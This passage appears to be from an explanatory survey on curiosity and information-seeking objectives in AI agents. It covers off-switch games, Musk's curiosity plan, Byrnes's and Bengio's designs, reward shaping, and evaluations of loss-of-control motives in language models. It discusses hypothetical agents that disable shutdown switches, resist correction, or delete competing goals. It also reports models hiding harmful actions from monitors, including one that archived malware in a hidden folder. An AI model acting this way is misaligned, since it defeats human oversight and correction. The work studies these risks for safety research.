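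In the original game, asking a question carries no penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results depend on this assumption. In the worked example, a robot that seeks only reward stops asking once the penalty for a question exceeds 0.4. Needless questions might also make people answer carelessly, which would raise $\varepsilon$ and give the robot less reason to defer when the decision matters.

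An agent that seeks information will also come to know things that people don't, and Garber and colleagues show how this can affect deference even if the agent only wants to help. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and they have these payoffs if the code runs:

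| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the user is better off when the assistant sometimes bypasses her, even though she is perfectly rational.

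Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. An agent that sought information about its user for its own sake could come close to knowing that much without planning to escape oversight. But keeping the agent ignorant wouldn't reliably make it defer, because Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which an assistant with less information defers less often.

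### When the agent is sure

Some critics think that deference based on uncertainty would not last even without a separate information objective. In the worked example, the advantage of waiting is $1-p$, which falls to zero as the robot becomes certain that the action is good. Once it is certain, the robot is indifferent between waiting and acting if the human is perfectly rational, and prefers to act if she might make a mistake.

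Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that a robot may have a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure what people want. The robot may prefer shutdown to acting on a guess, but it may also foresee a better option, which is to avoid shutdown, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act.

In the worked example, suppose the robot can disable the switch and find out for itself whether the action is good. If it then either acts or stops, it gets 0.6, the same as for deferring. But if it could do something else worth 0.5 whenever the action turned out to be bad, it would get $0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human is the robot's only source of information about the objective in their game, and that other sources could give it an incentive to disable the switch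 and learn first.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a reply to the objection from Russell, one of the game's inventors, in an exchange with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Russell argued that an agent could become completely certain of something false only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. Until it is certain, he argued, it will act cautiously and ask permission, even when it is only observing, since watching can use scarce resources or get in people's way. If the designers' starting assumptions left out people's exact values but included something very close, people could still do much better than they would without the agent's help.

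Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which happens well before it is certain. It then acts on its best estimate, and he thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave that estimate far from what they value. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent could end up with a wrong picture of human values that no further evidence would correct.

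An agent with a separate information objective would keep studying people past Yudkowsky's stopping point, when the answers no longer improve its choices. The extra study might correct some errors, but not one that the agent's starting assumptions rule out. The objective also increases the appeal of Arbital's extra option, avoiding shutdown to gather evidence, because gathering evidence is now a goal in itself.

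Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that we should expect uncorrectable errors because programmers make mistakes. In his example, a robot has a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward function. It can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the human knows. With the sign error, the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it and ignores an instruction to shut down. As a result, she loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since she can't gain more than 2 in any game, she can expect to lose overall, whatever she does.

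Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown instruction fixes this. The human can ask for the safe action and then switch off any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the fix fails if the robot can avoid situations where she can press the button. Carey considers giving the robot, when it is shut down, the reward it would have expected from continuing, so that it has no reason to avoid the button. Even a tiny benefit from getting rid of the button would then be reason enough to do so, and he suggests that the robot might find another use for the parts. A robot that also seeks information could benefit from taking the button apart to see how it works.

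## Curiosity as an AI's main goal

If an agent values information highly enough relative to reward, reward hardly affects what it does, and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent ignores reward altogether. Orseau's work was theoretical, but Elon Musk has proposed giving a powerful AI a similar goal, which he sees as a way to keep people safe.

### Musk's argument

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said it would build an artificial general intelligence with the overarching purpose of understanding the universe (Fortune, 2023). Scott Alexander quotes his reasoning in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Musk argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be on humanity's side because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality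 to use. He also feared that training an AI to be good could produce the exact opposite, which is known as the Waluigi effect.

Musk gave a fuller version of this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He thinks it foolish to assume that people could control machines with a million times their combined intelligence, so he puts his hopes in the machines' values. He argues that an AI trying to understand the universe would want intelligence to last and spread, because it can't understand anything unless it exists. It would also want to know what becomes of humanity. Patel asked why it wouldn't find robots more interesting. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free up enough material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and the AI would never see how people might have developed.

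This argument is stronger than the comparison with Mars because it only requires people to teach the AI more than it could learn by using their resources for something else, not to be the most interesting thing in the universe. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and an AI that already had the rest might learn very little from the extra. But the AI would presumably start out on Earth, where people use much of the land and nearly all the electricity, so it would give up far more by sparing them.

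Musk still held this view in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026. According to Huxiu's edited Chinese translation, *Musk's Latest Interview* (2026), he said the most important principle for alignment was to seek the truth as far as possible and build in curiosity about the universe. Huxiu's summary adds that a superintelligence would treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a reserve, watching from a distance.

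By December, Musk had also told Tablet magazine that he wanted to give AI American values such as freedom of action and thought, while admitting that much of the world doesn't share them (Freedom Bunker, *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God*, 2026). In Huxiu's summary of that interview, he suggests that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This resembles empowerment, measured for people instead of for the AI. It might protect people better than curiosity would, but it requires someone to choose whose values to build in, and avoiding that choice was one of the main attractions of the 2023 proposal.

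Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding agents for progress in compressing their observations, had already expressed a view like Musk's. He expects curious AIs to be fascinated by life and by the civilisation they came from, and to want to protect both, at least while they don't fully understand them. That qualification follows from his measure of curiosity, which gives an agent no reward for watching people once it can no longer improve how it compresses what it sees of them.

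### Studying people without protecting them

Alexander thinks that Musk's plan wouldn't work, and that it would be bad if it did. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or keep people in tanks and prod them. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

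The control group is a joke with a statistical basis. Suppose an AI has 1,000 people to study and wants to measure how much difference good treatment makes to them. If it treats $n_1$ people well and $n_2$ badly, the variance of its estimate, a measure of how far out it is likely to be, is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between people who get the same treatment. With 500 people in each group, this comes to $0.004\sigma^2$. With 900 treated well and 100 badly, it is about $0.011\sigma^2$, nearly three times as large. An agent that wanted only the most precise answer would treat half of them badly.

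When Patel asked whether people would fare any better than chimpanzees have, Musk answered that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. But people did that largely because some of them care about chimpanzees, and scientific curiosity has also put chimpanzees in laboratories. Another Fortune article (2023) describes a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills all but five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Even if Musk is right that a curious AI would preserve humanity, he needs a separate argument to show that it would treat people well.

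### Whether interest leads to preservation

The premise that an AI would preserve whatever interests it looks weakest once the AI knows a lot about people. Suppose it wants to know how often people keep a certain kind of promise, and starts with no idea. As with a lever whose chance of paying is unknown, it learns less from each successive case. After a hundred cases, with half the promises kept, it could learn about forty times as much from the first case of a similar, new question as from another case of this one. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they had found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

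Humanity may keep changing and so always offer something new to learn, as Musk could reply, but the AI would still compare people with whatever it could put in their place. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying human happiness, it might find intelligent lizards more interesting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, makes the same point about Musk's remark that people are more interesting than rocks. An AI that maximises something compares people with every alternative, not just with rocks. He adds that if identical robots are boring, the AI could vary them.

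In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book about superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths. The AI could use a wheat field for telescopes or computers instead of for feeding people whose habits it may already know well. Musk is right that the gain might be tiny. But if an AI with no other goal expected 1 unit of information a year from Earth with people and 1.01 units without them, it would choose Earth without people, however much it was learning elsewhere.

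Simulations might give an AI more information per unit of energy than people do. Alexander imagines the AI dissecting a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then running simulations, perhaps very crude ones. A machine with limited computing power can learn from running programs. Suppose a year of watching a real city yields 100 units of information and uses as much energy as simulating 50 cities that yield 10 units each. The simulations then provide five times as much information for the same energy. The AI might keep some real people to check its simulations against, but it wouldn't need all eight billion.

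An AI that seeks surprise or entropy could get more of it, and more easily, from random numbers than from people. Rewarding information gain instead solves this problem, but then whatever is truly random in human behaviour has no value to the AI.

Musk's phrase "understand the universe" is also ambiguous, since it could mean either learning a lot or having little left to learn. Mowshowitz points out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Alexander similarly imagines an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and which destroys the solar system because it can know everything about an empty one. An AI rewarded for information gain would have no such motive. If 20 bits of human history are still undecided, it can gain those 20 bits by watching, but not if it ends human history. An AI rewarded for having no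 uncertainty reaches its goal either way, but sooner by ending human history. Musk needs his AI to value learning, but his stated purpose fits the goal of having no uncertainty at least as well.

In the Tablet interview, Musk suggested that people could serve as a safeguard if digital minds prove fragile, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*. This reason for keeping people doesn't depend on their being interesting, so it might protect those who bored the AI. But it would protect only as many as the safeguard required, and only until the AI had built something sturdier.

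### Whether training could produce the goal

Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious. Developers reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, but many goals can lead to the same behaviour. An AI might pass every test of curiosity by uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to Neptune's moons, and still have an empty solar system as its goal. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would complicate matters.

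A developer could try to avoid this by rewarding the AI according to a formula such as information gain, so that nobody has to judge which actions look curious. But under such a formula, people have no special place among the things the AI could study. If human judges instead reward the AI for investigating what they find interesting, the developer has to decide whose interests count, which is much like deciding whose morality to program.

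Training an AI to be curious could also backfire through the Waluigi effect, in which training for a goal produces its opposite. Alexander sees little evidence that the effect is real, but if it is, the result could be an AI that loves boring moon rocks and hates interesting cities.

He accepts that xAI is no less able than other developers to give an AI the goal it wants, but he thinks its choice of goal makes the problem harder. Developers can practise on AI systems that follow orders, because such systems are already useful, and they hope to use later ones for alignment research, whereas a curious AI might prefer to study insects. Obedience is also easier to undo. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people, but he couldn't count on an AI that was curious from the start to stop.

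Yudkowsky and Soares think xAI's chatbot, Grok, has already shown how hard it is to engineer exact desires. After xAI instructed it not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is evidence that a plainly worded instruction can go badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence about curiosity, because xAI was changing what a chatbot would say and wasn't training an agent to seek information.

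Musk replied to Patel that future AI systems will learn by testing their ideas against reality, and that nothing can fool physics, since a rocket with a design error will blow up. Patel answered that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. He also pointed out that Soviet and Nazi scientists had discovered new physics. Musk's test would reward an AI for being right about rockets but wouldn't give it any reason to care about people. Musk also wants tools that can trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their source, which would help with any goal. He told Patel that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties.

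### Truth-seeking with social motives

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI alignment, would reward an AI for understanding things but wouldn't rely on this to make it care about people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) asks what the reward function should contain for a hypothetical AI that learns the way the human brain does. He tentatively favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" with read-only access to books and websites. It would work out what people could do about the dangers of superintelligence and tell them even if they didn't want to hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.

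Part of the reward would be a separate information objective, since the AI would find confusion unpleasant and understanding enjoyable. Byrnes doesn't think that this alone makes an AI any safer, because an agent with any goal has a reason to avoid confusion. He therefore adds two social rewards:

- Sympathy Reward is positive when the AI thinks that someone it regards as a friend feels pleasure, and negative when it thinks they feel displeasure. By itself, this might lead an AI to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips.
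- Approval Reward works in the same way, but only when the other person is thinking about the AI. Byrnes believes that in people this grows into pride in being a certain kind of person.

Byrnes explains how these could combine with a love of understanding through the example of a man who enjoys wine. The man comes to admire other people who enjoy it, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur himself. Byrnes hopes that an AI that enjoyed understanding things would likewise take pride in being honest and clear, and in sharing what it had worked out. He is still unsure about some details of how this happens in people.

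Musk's plan keeps people safe only while the AI finds them interesting, whereas the AI in Byrnes's plan could find people dull and still care about them. Byrnes's AI also only advises, and people decide what to do. But its motives have to be balanced. If Sympathy Reward is too strong, it overwhelms the other motives. If the AI cares too much about the future, Byrnes expects it to escape control and act on its own conclusions, and if it cares too little, it won't concentrate on what matters. He leans towards thinking a workable middle exists, because some people seem to be in it, but he doesn't know how to set the rewards to reach it. Even an AI with the right motives might give bad advice, or good advice that people ignore.

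### Understanding without acting

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, wants an AI that understands the world but doesn't act to learn more about it. He described this design, called Scientist AI, to Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in April 2026. Developers train language models to predict what a person would write next, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio would instead train a model to estimate the probability that a statement is true. He argues that such a predictor would have no goals, just as a weather model has no preference about the weather.

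If asked about the coin behind lever C, this predictor would give heads a probability of 50 per cent until someone else pulled the lever. Its goal, like that of an information-seeking agent, concerns what is true, but it doesn't choose its own observations. It therefore has no reason to keep people as specimens, acquire more telescopes or resist shutdown. It also can't walk into a trap to make its predictions easier, because it only answers questions.

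Bengio's first planned use for the predictor is as a guardrail. Before an untrusted AI agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and the developer's software could block the action if the estimate was too high. He has since extended the design to agents, which would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose accordingly. Information would have only instrumental value, so the agent would pull lever C only if the result could help with the user's goal. But if the user's goal were to learn as much as possible, the agent would again be a knowledge seeker, restrained only by the safety goal.

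At the time of the interview, the case for Scientist AI was mostly theoretical. Bengio had not yet published the mathematics behind his claimed safety guarantees, though he said a paper on the non-agentic version was coming. LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, but a model on the scale of the leading companies' systems would cost billions. Bengio said developers could reuse most of their existing techniques and data, and the result might be more capable as well as more honest. Wiblin doubted this, because if it were true, the companies would have good reason to invest in the idea. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand it yet and were too busy competing to try a different approach. Critics also fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

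The guarantees, if they hold, cover only harm the AI would cause because of goals nobody meant it to have. Bengio acknowledges that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail.

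## Whether the balance between the two goals lasts

Musk's plan and Byrnes's both depend on an AI keeping the motives it starts with. An agent's balance between reward and information could shift for several reasons. As the agent learns, it has less left to find out. If it can rewrite itself, it might delete one of its goals. And if developers train it with an information bonus, it may keep pursuing information after they remove the bonus.

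### Less to learn, and then more

An agent that maximises a weighted sum of reward and information can change its behaviour completely without any change in its objective. At first almost everything is new, so it acts mainly to gain information. Later it has little left to learn, because the total information it can expect to gain is limited by the entropy of its initial beliefs, so it acts mainly to gain reward. Designers usually want this shift, for example in a delivery robot that should learn its way around a building early on and later spend its time delivering parcels.

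Some information objectives never fade, however. Nedergaard's formula covers both kinds. In one, the bonus for reaching a state is $\beta/n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of visits so far. With $\beta = 1$, the hundredth visit earns only 0.01. In the other, the agent maximises

$$R(\pi) + \beta H(p_\pi)$$

where $R(\pi)$ is the reward its policy earns and $H(p_\pi)$ is the entropy of the distribution of states it visits. Suppose one room pays 1 unit of reward per step and another pays nothing. If $\beta$ is 1, $R$ is the average reward per step and the entropy is in nats, the best policy spends about 27 per cent of its time in the empty room. It does so forever, however well the agent knows the room.

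Even an objective that fades can regain influence if the world changes. Suppose the coin behind lever C has a 1 per cent chance of flipping on each turn. An agent that has just looked knows which way up the coin is. Ten turns later it is only 91 per cent sure, and looking again would gain it 0.44 bits. After fifty turns without looking, the gain would be 0.90 bits. If the exchange rate is 2 units of reward per bit and the alternative is lever B, with a reward of 0.9, an agent that plans one step ahead will look at the coin every eleventh turn for as long as it runs. If B stopped giving reward and the agent had to use lever A instead, it would look every sixth turn.

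Whether the balance lasts depends on what the designer wanted the agent to learn about. If the information-seeking objective covered only the rule that governs the coin, the agent would stop seeking information about the coin once it was confident of the 1 per cent.

A designer may well want exploration to resume when the environment changes, so that the delivery robot looks around again if builders move the walls. The danger is that exploration could also resume at a time nobody chose. Someone who has watched the robot deliver parcels for months might conclude that it has permanently stopped seeking information, when it has only run out of things to learn. The robot could then neglect its deliveries if it were moved to another building, or if someone kept rearranging the furniture to distract it.

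One of Hibbard's suggestions is to let the agent decide when to leave its training objective by checking how well its model predicts what happens. Afterwards it could alternate between the training objective and its mature goal, again depending on accuracy. This makes sense in a world that changes, but it runs into the noise problem. An agent surrounded by fair coins will never predict them better than chance, so it might never stop training. Checking whether its accuracy was still improving would be safer.

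### An agent that can rewrite itself

Hibbard also considers an agent that chooses two things at each step: an action, and the policy it will use from then on. The new policy could pursue a different goal. He proves that the agent will always keep its present policy if three conditions hold:

- It discounts the future by the same factor at every step.
- The environment can't read or change its program.
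- It changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof relies on the agent judging every option by its present utility function. To be better by that measure, another policy would have to make a better choice after at least one possible observation. But the present policy by definition makes the best choice after every observation, including the choice of which policy to use next, so no other policy can improve on it. Hibbard notes that Schmidhuber and Omohundro had reached similar conclusions.

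This result doesn't depend on what the agent values. It therefore also covers an agent that values a weighted sum of reward and information, because the agent's history determines both. If the agent deleted either term, its later self would pass up reward or information that it values now.

The third condition, that a change must be a strict improvement, matters more for information than for reward. An agent that is certain it has nothing left to learn would lose nothing by deleting its curiosity, and only this condition stops it. Hibbard's framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, but in a real machine the curiosity would take up some computing time. Suppose instead that an agent gives a 1 per cent chance to the world changing in a way that would offer it 10 more bits, and values each bit at 0.5 units of reward. Its curiosity is then worth 0.05 units, and it should delete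 the code if the time saved would earn it more reward than that.

An agent may also keep its objective and still behave in ways nobody wanted, for example by erasing a fact so that it can learn it again.

### Two policies with different goals

Hibbard's proof requires the agent to evaluate every change to itself by one objective. If control alternates between an exploring policy and a reward-seeking policy, and each evaluates changes only by its own goal, each may achieve its goal better by removing the other.

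Suppose the agent knows that lever B gives a reward of 0.9, and lever C now shows the result of a new coin flip on every pull, which is worth one bit of information. Ten turns are left, and the reward seeker acts on the odd turns and the explorer on the even ones. Either policy can also use one of its turns to disconnect the other permanently through a panel on the machine.

| What happens | Reward | Information | Sum at 0.9 units per bit |
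|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses the panel | 4.5 | 5 bits | 9.0 |
| The reward seeker disconnects the explorer on turn 1 | 8.1 | 0 bits | 8.1 |
| The explorer disconnects the reward seeker on turn 2 | 0.9 | 8 bits | 8.1 |

Each policy does better by its own measure if it uses the panel, so the policy that reaches the panel first determines which goal remains. An agent that judged the panel by the weighted sum of the two goals would leave it alone, because with these weights, using it would only waste a turn.

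The two policies might coexist if each depended on the other. If the levers' rewards kept changing, the explorer's discoveries could help the reward seeker. But those discoveries would have to raise the reward seeker's total by more than 3.6 units to make up for the turns it gives up, and it could do some exploring itself. The explorer might depend on the reward seeker to keep the battery charged.

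A policy can also keep control without a panel. Under Peterson and Verstynen's simplified rule, with the boredom threshold at zero, the agent explores whenever its last information gain was larger than its last reward. Suppose there are two turns left, and a new lever, D, works only once, gives a reward of 0.95 and shows a coin. If the reward seeker pulls D, it gains one bit, which is more than 0.95, so the explorer takes over and pulls C, leaving the total reward at 0.95. If the reward seeker pulls B both times, it learns nothing, stays in control and collects 1.8. A reward seeker that accounted for the switching rule would therefore avoid gaining information, even when the lever that provided it also gave more reward. One that planned as if it would always be in control would pull D.

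The same conflict can arise in an agent that trains first and pursues its mature goal later. If it could rewrite itself during training, and judged the change only by its training objective, it would cancel the switch to the mature goal. The designer can avoid this by covering both phases with one objective that depends on the date, so that the agent at every stage values exploring early and pursuing the mature goal later. Another option is to put the switching rule where neither policy can reach it, but the reward seeker could still avoid lever D, since doing so doesn't require changing the rule. These conclusions follow from the definitions, and an experiment might show that trained policies plan too poorly to exploit each other.

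### When a bonus leaves the goal alone

For now, developers change an agent's goals far more often than the agent does. Developers often add an information bonus during training only because it helps the agent find reward, and they would like to know whether the bonus also changes which policy is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus never does. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential when it moves to a new state $s'$:

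$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When the agent adds up these payments, nearly all the terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In an endless task with discounting and bounded potentials, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The bonus therefore shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. If the task has an end, the designer can set the final potential to zero to get the same result.

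*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites the case of a bicycle-riding agent whose designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each approach and never reaching the goal. If the reward were instead the change in a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, with no discounting, the agent would gain 3 for riding three metres closer and lose 3 for riding back, so a full circle would earn nothing.

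*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 introduction to the subject, warns that curiosity bonuses may not have this form and so may change which policy is best. According to Forbes and colleagues, Eck and colleagues extended the theorem in 2016 to potentials that depend on the agent's beliefs. Lever C illustrates both kinds of bonus. Suppose there is no discounting, and the potential is minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the coin. Looking at the coin lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0 and earns the agent 1. But the final potential has to be zero, so an agent that never looked also receives 1 at the end. Every policy collects the same total bonus, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to give up a pull to see the coin. If the designer removes the final bonus, only an agent that looks earns anything extra, and the agent has a separate information objective.

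Most curiosity bonuses come from a neural network that keeps changing during training, so nobody can write down a suitable potential in advance. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way round this. The agent receives its usual bonus $F_t$ until the last step of an episode, and then loses everything it has accumulated. If the episode has $N$ steps, numbered from 0, the deduction on the last one is

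$$\frac{F_{N-2}}{\gamma}+\frac{F_{N-3}}{\gamma^2}+\cdots+\frac{F_0}{\gamma^{N-1}}$$

Suppose an episode has three steps, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent earns bonuses of 1 and 0.5 on the first two. The deduction on the last step is about 1.79. Discounted to the start, the bonuses total 1.45, as does the deduction, so they cancel.

The proof requires that a bonus not depend on what the agent does later. Prediction error and random network distillation meet this condition. Most empowerment bonuses don't, because they depend partly on the actions that could follow a state. In tests on two small tasks, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the method stopped agents from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases they also learned faster.

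Curiosity bonuses are nearly always positive, so the method's large deduction at the end of an episode can teach an agent that the places it reaches late are bad. These may be the places it should explore. Forbes and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average bonus at every step.

Forbes and colleagues explain that the bonus helps, even though it always cancels, because the deduction comes so late that the agent has trouble connecting it with the bonus. They delay it deliberately so that the agent struggles to discover that the bonus is worthless in the long run. The method therefore relies on the agent learning slowly. An agent that planned well would see that the bonus cancels and would explore only as much as reward alone justified.

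The theorem also applies only to optimal policies. Training usually ends with a policy that isn't quite optimal, which could still show behavior learned from the bonus.

### Making the bonus give way to reward

Another approach keeps the bonus but limits what it can cost. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, describe a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, or EIPO. The agent maximises reward plus bonus, subject to earning as much reward as the best policy that ignores the bonus:

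$$\max_\pi J_{E+I}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_E(\pi')$$

Here $J_E$ is the expected total reward and $J_{E+I}$ also includes the bonus. Every policy that meets the constraint earns the same reward, so only the bonus can rank one above another. In its exact form, EIPO therefore gives reward strict priority over the bonus.

Nobody knows the maximum reward in advance, so the working version trains two policies, one on reward alone and one on the mixture. For the mixed policy, each step counts as

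$$(1+\alpha)\,r^E + r^I$$

where $r^E$ is the reward, $r^I$ is the bonus, and $\alpha$ is a number that the method adjusts as it goes. If the mixed policy earns less reward than the other one, $\alpha$ rises and reward counts for more. If it earns more, $\alpha$ falls and the bonus has more influence.

Chen and colleagues first tried this in a small world with a goal at the top and a corridor along the bottom, where red dots appeared in new places every episode and kept producing a bonus. An agent with an ordinary bonus tended to stay in the corridor and did worse than one with no bonus. EIPO did best. Its $\alpha$ fell over the first half million steps while the agent explored, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

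A comparison on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, measured the probability that one method improves on another, where 0.5 means that neither has an advantage. Random network distillation, added to the reward in the ordinary way, scored 0.49 against training on reward alone, helping in some games and hurting in others. EIPO with the same bonus scored 0.65 against reward alone and 0.59 against a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule.

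These results are good evidence that no single weighting of bonus against reward suits every task. In a smaller set of games, Chen and colleagues tried several fixed weights for the bonus in each game, and EIPO still did better. In most games $\alpha$ rose during training, but in some it fell. In Carnival, for example, the agent turned back towards exploration near the end, and its score jumped. Fading out the bonus would have moved the balance the wrong way. On the games where the ordinary bonus beat reward alone, EIPO was about as good as the best of the other bonus methods. When the bonus was based on prediction error, EIPO's advantage was less consistent, possibly because the settings didn't suit that bonus.

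The scores measure reward only in the games the agents trained on, so we can't tell from them how the agents would behave in a new environment, where curiosity might reduce their reward much more.

### What remains after the bonus

The training software calculates the bonus for seeking information, so the agent stops receiving it when training ends. Any curiosity that remains is part of the policy.

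Suppose developers train a household robot with an information bonus, then on reward alone. The second stage discourages exploring only where it lowers reward. If the robot has a habit of opening every cupboard it passes, and this barely lowers its reward in the training houses, the habit may survive. It could then cause trouble in a laboratory where some cupboards must stay shut. Further training can't correct the robot's behavior in situations that never come up in training.

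Finding such a habit wouldn't prove that the bonus caused it, because agents that train on reward alone also learn to explore. A fair test would train two copies of an agent, one with the bonus and one without, and finish training both on reward alone. The experimenter could then vary how much reward an agent loses by pulling lever C and measure how much each copy gives up to look at the coin.

Existing results are relevant to this question but don't answer it. Forbes and colleagues mention that agents with a random network distillation bonus become noticeably risk-seeking once they have used up the easy bonuses, but those agents were still receiving the bonus. EIPO suggests a possible precaution. It trains a reward-only policy partly on experience gathered by a curious policy, and a developer could deploy only the reward-only policy. In the Atari experiments, however, the two policies shared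 part of a network, so some of the curious policy's habits might carry over.

For language models, it is less clear that the bonuses would teach curiosity at all. Most of them reward varied or unfamiliar answers, which a model can produce while working on a single mathematics problem. Once such a bonus is removed, the model is more likely to keep giving varied answers than to be curious about the world.

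### Measuring curiosity in language models

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models for a tendency to explore beyond their assigned task. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, two DeepSeek models and five from Alibaba's Qwen family. Three of the Qwen models took the tests a second time without writing out their reasoning first.

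Curiosity was one of five motives that the researchers treated as possible sources of misalignment. The others were self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The curiosity score, from 0 to 1, is the average of two tests:

- In 200 ambiguous requests, how often did the model ask for clarification?
- In 150 multiple-choice questions, how often did it choose to explore something unknown at some cost to safety?

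Curiosity scores were generally low, while many models scored around 0.5 or higher for sycophancy and for bias towards AI. Scores for self-preservation and power-seeking were in between. For Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers later chose to retrain only the motives that scored above 0.3, which excluded curiosity. When the Qwen models wrote out their reasoning, their average score across all five motives rose by 18 to 33 per cent, with the largest effect on bias towards AI.

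A model that asked for clarification 60 per cent of the time and never took a risk to explore would have an average score of 0.3, the same as a model that never asked but took the risk 60 per cent of the time. The second model would be much more worrying. The first would often be doing what a good assistant should, since asking what someone means has instrumental value and leaves the decision to them.

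Huang and colleagues also built 400 simulated cases in which a model could do something harmful and hide it from a monitor. They combined each model's scores for motive, capability and evasion into one number, which correlated at 0.84 with how often the model failed. This supports the combined score but is weaker evidence about curiosity, which makes up only a fifth of one of the three parts.

A quarter of the cases were meant to involve curiosity. In one kind, an agent collecting data from approved web pages comes across a link to private files. In another, an agent has to analyse malware and destroy it, and fails if it secretly keeps a copy. However, the published malware example includes an instruction to archive part of the sample in a hidden folder before deleting it. The model listed this as one of its tasks and did it. This is evidence that the model would follow a harmful instruction,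 but it is little evidence of whether the model was curious.

Retraining Qwen3.5-27B gave no sign that curiosity was behind many of its failures. The model initially failed in 32 per cent of the cases. Fine-tuning it against self-preservation, bias towards AI and sycophancy lowered this to 25 per cent. Fine-tuning it against all five motives, including curiosity, also gave 25 per cent, and damaged its general abilities more. The comparison is only a hint, because both versions had roughly the same total training and the second therefore had less practice on each motive.

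Test results of this kind can also depend heavily on how the researchers describe the situation. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed 21 language-model agents in realistic situations where nobody asked for anything harmful, and used another model to judge whether they did anything risky. The results changed a lot with the agent's persona and with whether the situation was presented as real, but little with the sampling settings. If a model explores forbidden files in one persona and not in another, a single score can't measure how much it values information.

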